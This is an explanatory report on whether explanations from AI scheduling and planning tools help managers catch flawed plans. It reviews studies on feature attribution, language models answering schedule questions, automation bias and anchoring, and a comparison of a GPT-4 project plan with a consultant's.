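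In a survey of 34 people, the introduction, the scenarios and the game each got about a third of the votes for the most helpful part, and the questions and quiz got 9%. After using the site, 79% said they had more confidence in shift plans made by AI. The same share thought the shift planner needs to understand the system to adapt and explain schedules. Only some participants resembled the production workers the site was meant for. Greater confidence is also welcome only if the plans are good, and it doesn't show whether explanations help people catch bad ones.

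### Explaining the forecast behind the plan

All the methods so far explain what a solver did with its data. If the manager asks why the refit needs three electricians, these methods can show that 480 hours of work have to fit into four weeks. She may then ask where the 480 hours came from, and answering that requires explaining the forecast.

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. The division is exact for the simple formula of 4 hours per socket and 40 per floor, where 100 sockets account for 400 hours and two floors for 80. For a neural network, the software has to estimate the shares. Powell and Riccardi mention one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and scores each input's relevance.

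These scores can be misleading when inputs act together. Suppose a ward's forecast is three absences on any day in term time and on a Tuesday in the school holidays, but five on a Monday in the holidays. The two extra absences come from the combination. A method could credit one to "Monday" and one to "holiday", or both to "holiday", and no calculation can settle which is right. A rule such as "on Mondays in the school holidays, expect five" would describe the pattern better. Some methods extract such rules from a model, along with the conditions that would reverse its decision, although a short rule may only roughly approximate a complicated model.

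An attribution also shows what drives the model's predictions, which may differ from what causes absences on the ward. If the ward always schedules training on Mondays, the network may assign the training's effect to "Monday".

### Letting a language model answer

Many managers would rather type a question than choose from a menu, and a language model can reply in plain words. Powell and Riccardi tested whether two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, could answer questions about a schedule just by reading it. They used ten benchmark schedules, ranging from 15 jobs on 15 machines to 30 jobs on 20 machines. For each schedule, the models received a table of processing times, a table of start times, the rules and three worked examples.

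The researchers repeated 15 standard questions with random jobs, machines and times. Seven were about swaps, such as whether two jobs on a machine could exchange start times. Four were about whether a time could increase by a certain number of minutes, and four were about whether it could decrease. The models had to begin with "yes" or "no" and then explain. A separate program worked out whether the change was feasible, and an answer counted as correct if its yes or no matched the program's result.

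| Type of question | GPT-4 | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 67% | 17% |
| Increase | 60% | 33% |
| Decrease | 49% | 57% |
| Overall | 59% | 35% |

Powell and Riccardi call these results promising, but random guessing would get half of such questions right. The scoring was also lenient, since some swap questions had two possible outcomes and an answer matching either counted as correct. LLaMA's score on swaps is low enough to suggest a systematic mistake, and a manager who assumed the opposite of each answer would have been right 83% of the time. GPT-4 scored between 57% and 63% on the seven smallest schedules and between 51% and 55% on the three larger ones, although Powell and Riccardi conclude that the size of the schedule made little difference.

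The wrong answers also sounded relevant and complete. Powell and Riccardi measured how fully each response referred to the jobs and machines in the question, and both models scored about 0.95 out of 1, with LLaMA slightly ahead. They did not check whether the explanations were true, so a correct "yes" with a false explanation counted as a success. A manager who judged the answers by how relevant and complete they sounded could not have told which model was better.

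Both models are several generations old, and the researchers deliberately left out prompting techniques that might have helped, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. Newer models may do far better on the same questions, so 59% is a poor guide to what a manager would get in late 2026. However, the design relies on the language model to decide whether a change is possible, even though a program can check this exactly, and a better model would only reduce that weakness.

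More recent systems divide the work between a language model and a solver. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a design in which the language model turns a question such as "can we still meet demand if we shut down this factory?" into a small change to the mathematical model. The solver computes the new plan, and the language model puts the result into words.

Lera-Leri and colleagues use a similar division for "why not?" questions. Their software finds the minimal set of conflicting constraints, describes each one in a standard phrase and links those that concern the same decisions. A language model then writes the explanation from this network of reasons. The researchers tested the method on degree plans and on the resource-constrained project scheduling problem, making it one of the few explanation methods tried on projects. The language model included more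 of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors when it had the network. Language models reasoning alone sometimes wrongly conclude that an alternative is impossible, which could lead a manager to drop a good idea.

Mistakes can still enter at either end. "Can Priya start later?" might mean later in the day or later in the week, and if the software picks the wrong meaning, the manager gets a correct answer to a question she did not ask. Lera-Leri and colleagues limit this risk by having an expert prepare the types of question and their translations in advance. But someone has to do this for every new kind of plan, and managers can only ask the types of question the expert foresaw.

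### Correct explanations of wrong data

All these methods explain the model, which may not match the real project. Suppose that B is estimated at 6 days but actually takes 1. With A first, B ends on day 3 and D ends on day 7. With C first, D ends on day 5 and B ends on day 7. The project finishes on day 7 in either order, but the software's explanation was that putting C first would delay the project by four days. That explanation is faithful to the model, because the solver used six days for B. But if a client has asked for C by day 4, the manager will refuse the request to avoid a delay that would not happen.

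The explanation at least shows her which number to check. It attributes the delay to B, so she can ask the crew how long B will take. The counterfactual also helps, because it shows that doing A first is still better unless B takes only a day. If the crew says three days, she can keep the plan. But nothing in the explanation marks the six-day estimate as doubtful, so she has no more reason to question it than any other number on the screen.

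Predicted durations can be wrong even when planners are very careful. Agrawal and colleagues report that activities on NASA's earlier Mars Science Laboratory mission took on average 28% less time than predicted, because the estimates were so cautious. Crosscheck works from predicted durations, so it can correctly explain that an activity does not fit into the schedule even though there would have been time for it on Mars.

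Missing facts cause the same problem. In the refit, an attribution will trace the 480-hour forecast to the sockets and the floors, because the model has no input for the old cabling. If the manager asks, "Why not four electricians?", the software will answer that a fourth would finish the work a week before the deadline, when in fact she needs four to meet it.

Some explanation methods assume that the software is right. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey of the field, describes an approach called model reconciliation, which compares the system's model of the problem with the user's and tries to correct the user's. This helps if the manager does not know that an electrician is on leave. If she knows about the cabling and the software's model leaves it out, the correction would push her towards the wrong answer. The survey notes that the user's knowledge can also be used to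 correct the system's model. In the refit, the manager would replace 480 hours with 640 and solve again, and the new plan would have four electricians.

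## Do explanations help people reject bad recommendations?

An explanation can be popular without improving anyone's decisions. Suppose the software recommends three electricians for the office refit, with the explanation that the sockets and floors need 480 hours of work. The manager may like this explanation because it is short and clear, and it may help her understand the plan and trust the system more. But if the old cabling means the job needs four electricians, the explanation has improved her decision only if it leads her to reject the plan.

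According to the preliminary findings of *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing what people do. Trust and reliance can move in the opposite direction to good judgement. If a new explanation persuaded the first manager in the earlier example to accept all 100 recommendations, a survey might record a large rise in trust, but her good decisions would fall from 92 to 80.

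### What project managers report

The most direct evidence on project managers is a survey, *Enhancing Project Management Decision-Making with Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Wagan and Sidra, 2025). It analysed 233 responses to an online questionnaire for experienced project managers in fields such as technology, construction, healthcare and finance. The questions covered explainable AI, trust, understanding and decision quality. Wagan and Sidra used structural equation modelling, which tests how well an assumed chain of influences fits the correlations between answers. They assumed that explanations increase trust and understanding, which in turn improve decisions. All the links were positive, and the model accounted for 53% of the variance in decision quality.

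The 53% figure means that the managers' other answers accounted for about half of the differences in how they rated decision quality, not that explanations made decisions 53% better. Managers who like their software may rate everything high and those who are fed up with it may rate everything low, so their answers would be strongly correlated even if explanations had no effect on what they approved. Managers may also trust the software more because their projects have gone well, which reverses the assumed direction of cause and effect. And a manager who approved a flawed plan without noticing the flaw would have no reason to rate her decisions lower.

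The survey shows that experienced managers associate explanations with trust and understanding, which may affect whether they use the software. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to give people recommendations of known quality, with and without explanations, and count how many bad ones they accept. No such controlled trial with practising project managers appears to have been published. The available experiments involve other people, and mostly tasks very different from project planning.

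### Experiments that counted decisions

Many early experiments paired people with an AI that was much more accurate than they were, so anything that made them follow its advice more often would raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

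On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, the figure was 88%, not a significant change. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

These averages combined two opposing effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them may have taught people to rely on the AI less.

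Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. For the beer reviews, 53% found explanations useful when one of the researchers had picked the highlighted phrases by hand, compared with 38% when software had picked them, but accuracy was about the same with both. A firm that chose between these explanations by asking its staff would have paid for hand-picked highlights without getting better decisions.

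Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a better result by making mistakes easier to spot. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. In their experiments, crowd workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its suggestion by highlighting a path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

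In the first experiment, with 340 participants, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. The path made no difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, probably because people could already solve these by eye, so the path saved them little work.

Another 170 people were given the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. In a test with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

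A manager with forty approvals waiting faces a similar trade-off between effort and reward, but the errors in a bad project plan are rarely as obvious as a line drawn through a wall.

### The newest evidence

The hospital study by Rollwagen and colleagues, in which uncertainty bands confused many participants, is the closest recent test to a planning task. In another part of the study, the 16 nurses and ward managers decided whether to accept six suggested changes to a shift plan without explanations and six with them. Each explanation was a short phrase, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Of 49 remarks about the explanations, 32 were positive and four negative. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of the six without, and their confidence hardly changed.

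Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, and the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues took this as a sign that people used the explanation as a substitute for checking the plan. That may be right, but reading the extra text would shift the shares somewhat anyway. Three participants did not notice the explanations.

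With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also counted how many suggestions people accepted without scoring whether those suggestions were sound, so accepting four bad suggestions would look the same in the results as accepting four good ones.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations from a language model, and distinguished cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. People relied on the AI more when they had explanations, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. People also took much longer over the most persuasive explanations without becoming more accurate, so a slow approval is not proof of careful checking.

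*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of many experiments with 4,589 participants in total. On average, people did better with AI advice and explanations than with no AI, but the explanations added only a small gain over the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small gain may be an overestimate. The type of explanation did not have a significant effect by itself.

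Explanations can have a small average effect because they help in some tasks and do harm in others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes from its experiments that the value of AI support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the AI's errors. It is also hard to know which results apply to managers. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) criticise researchers for often using tasks without a realistic context and testing too little with the intended users. They add that experts rely less on explanations of single recommendations because experts can often decide from the raw data. An experienced site manager may therefore be harder to mislead than a crowd worker, but may also ignore a helpful explanation.

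### The argument that explanations must allow checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. This could explain why a highlighted path helps when highlighted words do not. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, and people can follow that account without learning whether the answer is right. For example, a program may wrongly call a film review positive and highlight the praise for the special effects, which is a credible reason even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. An AI can also give a poor reason for a correct answer. A person who recognizes that the reason is poor may then reject the answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

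Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation and whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five results where the explanation allowed verification, including those from the maze experiments. Of the 24 where it did not, the combination failed to do better in 21. In the other three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, the combination did better, but it did just as well when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

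They also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful. If a language model writes out the sum that gives 12 days with C first, the manager can check it whether or not the solver reached its answer that way. A complete list of a large forecasting model's weights would be faithful but useless for checking the forecast.

In a variation on the maze that is especially relevant to schedules, there are three usable exits and the question is which is closest. Fok and Weld predict that showing only a path to the recommended exit would not help, but showing the shortest path to each exit would, because people could compare them. They did not test this, but it matches the earlier distinction between feasible and optimal plans. A calendar shows the manager that the plan with A first works, but she also needs to see the best plan with C first to tell which is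 better.

### How well the argument holds up

The clean split in the 29 results is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, which makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can respond to any failure by saying that checking was still too difficult. A stronger test would rate the explanations before anyone knew the results.

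The maze experiments support the argument but also show that it needs refining. The written directions allowed people to verify the answer but did not help them, and the highlighted path helped only in large mazes. An explanation that makes checking possible must therefore also save a good deal of effort compared with solving the problem unaided. Haag's finding that the type of explanation has no significant effect is compatible with this, because the same type can be easy to check in one task and useless in another. For example, highlighting lets people verify an answer when it marks the sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace, but not when it marks praise in a film review. But Haag's finding doesn't confirm the argument, since the result would be the same if explanations never helped.

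Some explanations expose a mistake without letting people verify the answer. Fok and Weld acknowledge this and give the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this knows to distrust the diagnosis, although she still does not know whether the patient has cancer. Likewise, if a forecast of electrical work depends mostly on the client's name, the manager has good reason to question it. Fok and Weld think errors this obvious are rare.

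Many planning estimates also cannot be checked when the manager has to decide. An estimate of 480 hours may be the best one available and still turn out wrong because an electrician falls ill. Fok and Weld accept that verification is less useful when chance plays a large part. They propose judging reliance on an AI by whether it could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time. By that standard, a manager who approves a well-founded estimate has decided well even if the job overruns.

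People who detect a mistake must also be able to correct it. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI is right. The AI is right 10% of the time, and when it is wrong they solve the problem themselves. Working alone, the first person is right 80% of the time and the second 50%. Both reject every wrong answer, but with the AI the first is right 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82% of the time and the second only 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%.

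Finally, the argument applies only to single decisions. A ward manager who learns from January's explanations that the software doesn't account for staff training days can use that knowledge every month. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can do, and that explanations can help developers find faults in it. A laboratory experiment that tests single decisions would miss these benefits, which may be considerable in weekly rostering and smaller in a one-off project.

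### Which explanations would expose a flawed schedule

The verification argument implies that explanations of a schedule should help more when they refer to things the manager can count, add up or go and look at. The table compares some possible explanations. This comparison is a prediction from the experiments above, and nobody has tested it on project managers.

| Explanation | What the manager can check | What she could still miss |
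|---|---|---|
| The 480 hours are 100 sockets at 4 hours and two floors at 40 | The counts, the rates and whether any work is missing | Work that she does not know about either |
| C, then A, then B takes 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 days | The sum, and whether B really has to wait for A | A wrong duration that looks normal |
| The best plan with C first, shown beside the recommended plan | Whether both plans are feasible and how they differ | A third plan that is better than both |
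| "Reduction of overstaffing" | Whether that shift has more staff than the forecast requires | A wrong forecast, or harm elsewhere in the roster |
| "Number of floors" had a large influence on the forecast | Whether the factor seems plausible | Almost any error in the forecast |
| "This plan finishes four days sooner" | Nothing, unless she can see the other plan | Almost any error in the plan |

Explanations that only predict a good result may make people more likely to follow bad recommendations. In the pilot study reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation and 70.9% of the time when the explanation was a predicted outcome. When the explanation gave the factors behind the recommendation, the figure was 62.5%, so this kind of explanation did no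 obvious harm, but it didn't help people catch errors either. These are pilot results, and answers varied widely between participants.

The form of an explanation matters as well as its content. In the mazes, people checked a line drawn on the map but not the same route written out beside it. Software may likewise help a manager more by marking the six days B needs on the calendar, next to the specialist's two jobs, than by explaining in a paragraph that B is on the longest chain. A conflict between three rules is also much easier to check than one between thirty, even if both are correct.

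In the maze study, the researchers designed every wrong suggestion to come with a path that visibly broke a rule. Errors in a schedule can be harder to spot. A plan that fails because of something missing from the software's data, such as the road closure that one of the Finnish managers described, breaks none of the rules in the system, so the software has no violation to mark in blue.

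## How often do people approve AI recommendations that are wrong?

In recent experiments, the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted ranged from less than one in ten to more than two in three. The rate depended on who the people were, how easy the mistake was to see and what the researchers counted as acceptance. None of these experiments involved project managers approving plans.

### Acting on bad advice and missing what the software misses

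Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Managers make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, such as approving three electricians despite the old cabling, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem the software failed to flag, such as a missing safety inspection.

Researchers measure errors of commission by giving people some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many people accept them. But some of those people would have made the same mistake without the advice. In a stricter method, people decide alone first and then see the advice, and researchers count only the cases where someone changes a right answer to a wrong one.

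The rate also depends on whether researchers divide by the number of wrong recommendations or by the number of all recommendations, and published studies do both. Suppose the software makes 100 plans, 20 of them flawed, and a manager approves 5 of the flawed ones. She has approved 25% of the flawed plans, which is 5% of all plans. If a better version of the software makes only 4 flawed plans per 100 and she approves one of them, the share of all plans that are flawed and approved falls to 1%, although she is no better at spotting flaws.

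Measuring errors of omission requires a comparison with people working without the software. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) made this comparison with experts who marked and labelled passages of text. Of the passages the software made no suggestion for, the median expert working alone marked 74%, while the median expert with suggestions marked 58%. The suggestions made experts worse at finding what the software had missed, but they helped overall, since experts who had them found slightly more passages in total.

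The same experts also made errors of commission. When the software picked the right passage but gave it the wrong label, the median expert accepted the label unchanged 17% of the time. A firm that tested its managers only on bad suggestions would detect these errors, but not failures to notice something the software left out, such as a missing inspection.

### An experiment with airline pilots

The classic experiment closest to project planning is about rerouting a flight in mid-air. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) studied 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Like a project manager, a pilot changing a route has to rely on forecasts and weigh several goals, including safety, fuel and arrival time.

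The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning system. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched routes on a map and the computer calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. Another version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and then ask for the shortest route within them. The most automated version had all these tools and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. Pilots could always reject the proposal and plan their own route.

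All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, the computer proposed a poor route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. The pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong, and the researchers wanted to find out whether an automatic proposal would stop them from using that knowledge.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment and reports that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With ten pilots per design, that could mean eight pilots against two or only four against one, and a difference of four against one could easily happen by chance. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain.

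The pilots thought aloud, and their comments on another case suggest how a proposal might have such an effect. A pilot who had to sketch his own routes remarked that the storm could move further south than forecast, and he adjusted a route to allow for it. Another, who asked the computer for a route, said that it looked like "about what I would have in mind", then checked it for turbulence and rain and compared its distance, fuel and time with those of the original route. These checks were sensible, but they relied on the same forecast that the computer had used. Similarly, a manager who checks only that 480 hours of electrical work fit into four weeks would not discover that the estimate is wrong.

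### Mistakes that are easy or hard to see

The largest of the recent experiments shows that how often people approve wrong answers depends heavily on the type of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 US online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures from company reports, but the researchers had written them to control the mistakes. Each worker saw ten tables from the reports, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

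| Mistake in the suggested figure | Workers who accepted it | A similar mistake in a project plan (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 18% | 480 hours entered as 840 |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | About 23% | Hours taken from the wrong floor |
| A figure that breaks the definitions in the instructions | 69% | Hours that leave out work the contract includes |

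Workers could catch a slip by comparing the number with the source table on the screen. The definitions were on the screen too, but applying them took some understanding of the subject. Lacking that understanding also led people to reject a correct figure. Only 21% of workers judged it correctly, because doing so required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

Each of these percentages is based on very few tables, so the exact values matter less than the gap between them. Many flaws in a project plan probably belong in the bottom row. A manager can see that 840 does not match 480, but she has to know what the job involves to see that a plan is missing work.

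### Cadets and the public

In another experiment, a more knowledgeable group did better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

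On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. These rates are roughly double because they exclude the trials in which the AI was right, which made up about half of the total.

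Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people gained experience with AI in between. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct. The public got 52%, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this gap in skill as well, but it is hard to make two such different groups comparable.

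Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably misleading. The researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not change their answer, and the number of trials suggests that this included people who had already given the correct answer before the AI recommended it. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 519 trials. The researchers counted 516, so they can have excluded very few trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI.

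### Estimates drawn towards the software's number

A project manager often has to estimate a duration or a cost rather than choose between two answers, so she can move part of the way towards the software's number without accepting it outright. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has already seen.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied anchoring in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. The AI was a working model that made its own mistakes, and it was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

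The experts' final estimates were close to a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. In the refit, the manager's estimate is 640 hours and the software's is 480, so these weights would give about 0.55 × 640 + 0.44 × 480 = 563 hours, ignoring a constant in the researchers' formula. She would still ask for four electricians, but she would budget 77 hours too few.

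Giving the AI nearly half the weight can be reasonable, since averaging two estimates makes sense when they are independent and equally good. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but they also moved towards its number when it was poor, although less strongly.

To count outright errors, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for a certain DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts moved their original estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The researchers report those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is a share of all 560 estimates, not of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give the same estimate twice and no group repeated the task without the AI.

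### How far experience protects a manager

Some studies find no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed explanation studies and criticised their lack of realistic tasks. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though their list of nine repeats one reference, so the true count may be eight. The bias tended to be weaker when experts did tasks from their real work. The count gives small and large studies equal weight and does not measure how often people went wrong. Still, these findings are a reason not to assume that an experienced manager will accept bad plans as readily as an online worker accepts a wrong emissions figure.

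The pathologists fit this pattern. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate in full). They sorted the pathologists into four bands of experience, and each step up was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance. Other things being equal, the most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. But the scale measured reliance on good and bad advice alike, and Rosbach and colleagues note that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right. Experienced managers may therefore reject more good plans as well as more bad ones.

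Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. All the pilots were very experienced, so the study could not compare them with beginners. It shows that experienced professionals can differ widely in how they handle a computer's plan.

Experience probably helps most when a manager can form her own view of the software's proposal. Someone who has run twenty refits knows roughly how long the wiring takes and may be suspicious of 480 hours in an old building. She doesn't have a similar sense of the best order for 300 tasks that share staff and equipment. The pathologists had also made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, which a manager who opens a finished plan usually hasn't done.

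In the emissions task, workers with a more favourable view of AI let more errors through and were less accurate. Something else about these workers may explain the difference, because Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the workers had answered the questions about attitudes. The pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a manager's confidence in a plan she has just approved is weak evidence that she checked it.

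### Conditions that change how often people go wrong

The evidence that time pressure causes careless approval is mixed. The pathologists made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. The AI led them into an error equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times out of 280 in each condition, but the errors were larger under pressure. In those cases, their estimates were wrong by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, and the weight they gave the AI's number rose from 0.41 to 0.48. With only 19 cases in each condition, the difference in size could be partly chance. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. They point out that pressure in a clinic comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, and the same is true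 of a manager with forty approvals waiting.

Workload is an older explanation for automation bias. Most research has linked the bias to people doing several tasks at once. Other studies have found it in people with a single task, perhaps because the software's output was hard to verify. A manager who approves rosters between meetings may be handling several tasks and also find the rosters hard to verify.

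A good track record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. But Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found no difference in how people handled the next seven. Three suggestions are far fewer than a year of good rosters, so this result does not rule out trust building more slowly. A good record also gives managers a sound reason to check less. If 98 plans in 100 are sound, a manager who checks every plan will usually find nothing, and she may stop looking before a flawed one arrives.

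People also respond to what they are told about a system. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. This is reasonable if the description is accurate. If a vendor exaggerates its testing, managers who respond the same way would accept more bad plans.

The maze experiments showed that the effort of checking matters, and the effort of correcting a mistake matters too. In the emissions task, half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other workers and approved more wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by more than 100 experts, cites this as evidence of how mental shortcuts lead to automation bias, but does not mention that accuracy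 held up. Workers who had to enter a figure handled 68% of suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the other workers, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Accuracy was the same in both groups in a statistical model that allowed for other differences between the workers.

That result would be less reassuring in a project. The score counts a missed error and a needless correction as equally bad, but approving a plan without a safety inspection can do far more harm than querying a plan that has one. Planning software often lets managers approve a plan with one click, while changing it may require a new figure, a written reason and another run of the solver. If managers respond like the workers, this extra effort will lead them to make fewer needless changes but miss more flaws.

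Personal accountability has the thinnest evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and that researchers have proposed making people more accountable as a remedy in areas other than AI. The results for financial rewards conflict. Larger payments reduced errors in the mazes, but a 75 pence bonus, which only the most accurate 10% of workers could win, made no clear difference in the emissions task. A manager who has to answer for an overrun has more reason to check the plan. But if she expects more blame for changing the software's plan than for approving it, accountability could push her towards approval.

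### Why no single rate applies to project plans

These figures measure different things and can't be applied directly to a firm's project plans. The 7% for pathologists is a share of all decisions, while the 18% for the public in the aircraft experiment is a share of the decisions in which the AI was wrong. A widely cited review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that wrong advice from medical software raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26% compared with having no advice.

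Researchers also decided how often the advice would be wrong. More than half of the scored suggestions in the emissions task were wrong, and so was about half of the advice about aircraft. A firm would stop using planning software that failed so often, so managers see far fewer flawed plans, mixed in with months of sound ones.

A manager also approves all of a plan's many decisions together. Suppose a plan has ten separate flaws and she has an 80% chance of catching each one, which is about how well the workers did with confused digits. If catching one flaw does not affect her chance of catching another, she would catch all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so about nine in ten such plans would still contain at least one flaw when she approved them.

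## Can managers review project plans written by language models and AI agents?

Managers have less to rely on when they review a plan drafted by a language model than when they review one from scheduling software, even though the two plans can look much alike and the language model's may come with a paragraph of reasons.

A solver's schedule satisfies every constraint entered, and the manager can look up what the solver was minimising. A language model instead writes the plan piece by piece, each piece being a likely continuation of the text so far. Even if the brief specifies the earliest possible finish date and the model compares alternatives as it writes, it may miss the best plan or put the same electrician on two sites at once.

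In the four-task project, for example, a language model might put C before A. That schedule breaks no rules, so it would pass a feasibility check, but it ends on day 12 instead of day 8. The model's explanation might be that C is the specialist's longest task. This sounds sensible but doesn't justify the order, because the finish date depends on the follow-on tasks.

### An early comparison with a project manager

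*Who is better in project planning?* (Barcaui and Monat, 2023) compared a plan by the language model GPT-4 with one by a consultant with ten years' experience. The consultant had spent about three weeks planning a real mobile app for booking beauty services. About a month later, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same requirements and got a full plan from it in about 15 rounds of prompts.

| | GPT-4 | Consultant |
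|---|---|---|
| Activities in the schedule | 25 | 175 |
| Duration | 12 months | 15 months |
| Cost | $105,000 | $258,606 |

GPT-4's schedule had few links between tasks, ran many of them in parallel and made little allowance for who would be available. Its plan was more complete than the consultant's in other respects. It listed 13 main deliverables rather than six, and it budgeted for equipment, which the consultant's resource plan left out.

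Simple arithmetic gives a reason to question GPT-4's cost estimates, which Barcaui and Monat call comprehensive. The monthly costs start at $20,000 and end at $14,000, but the total for twelve months is $105,000, so the ten months in between would have to average $7,100. Either costs are unusually low in the middle of the project or the total does not match the monthly figures.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one project and one consultant, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The researchers judged the plans themselves, knowing which was which. They compared the plans with each other rather than with how the project turned out, so the consultant's figure of 15 months may be wrong too.

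### How often the plans break the rules

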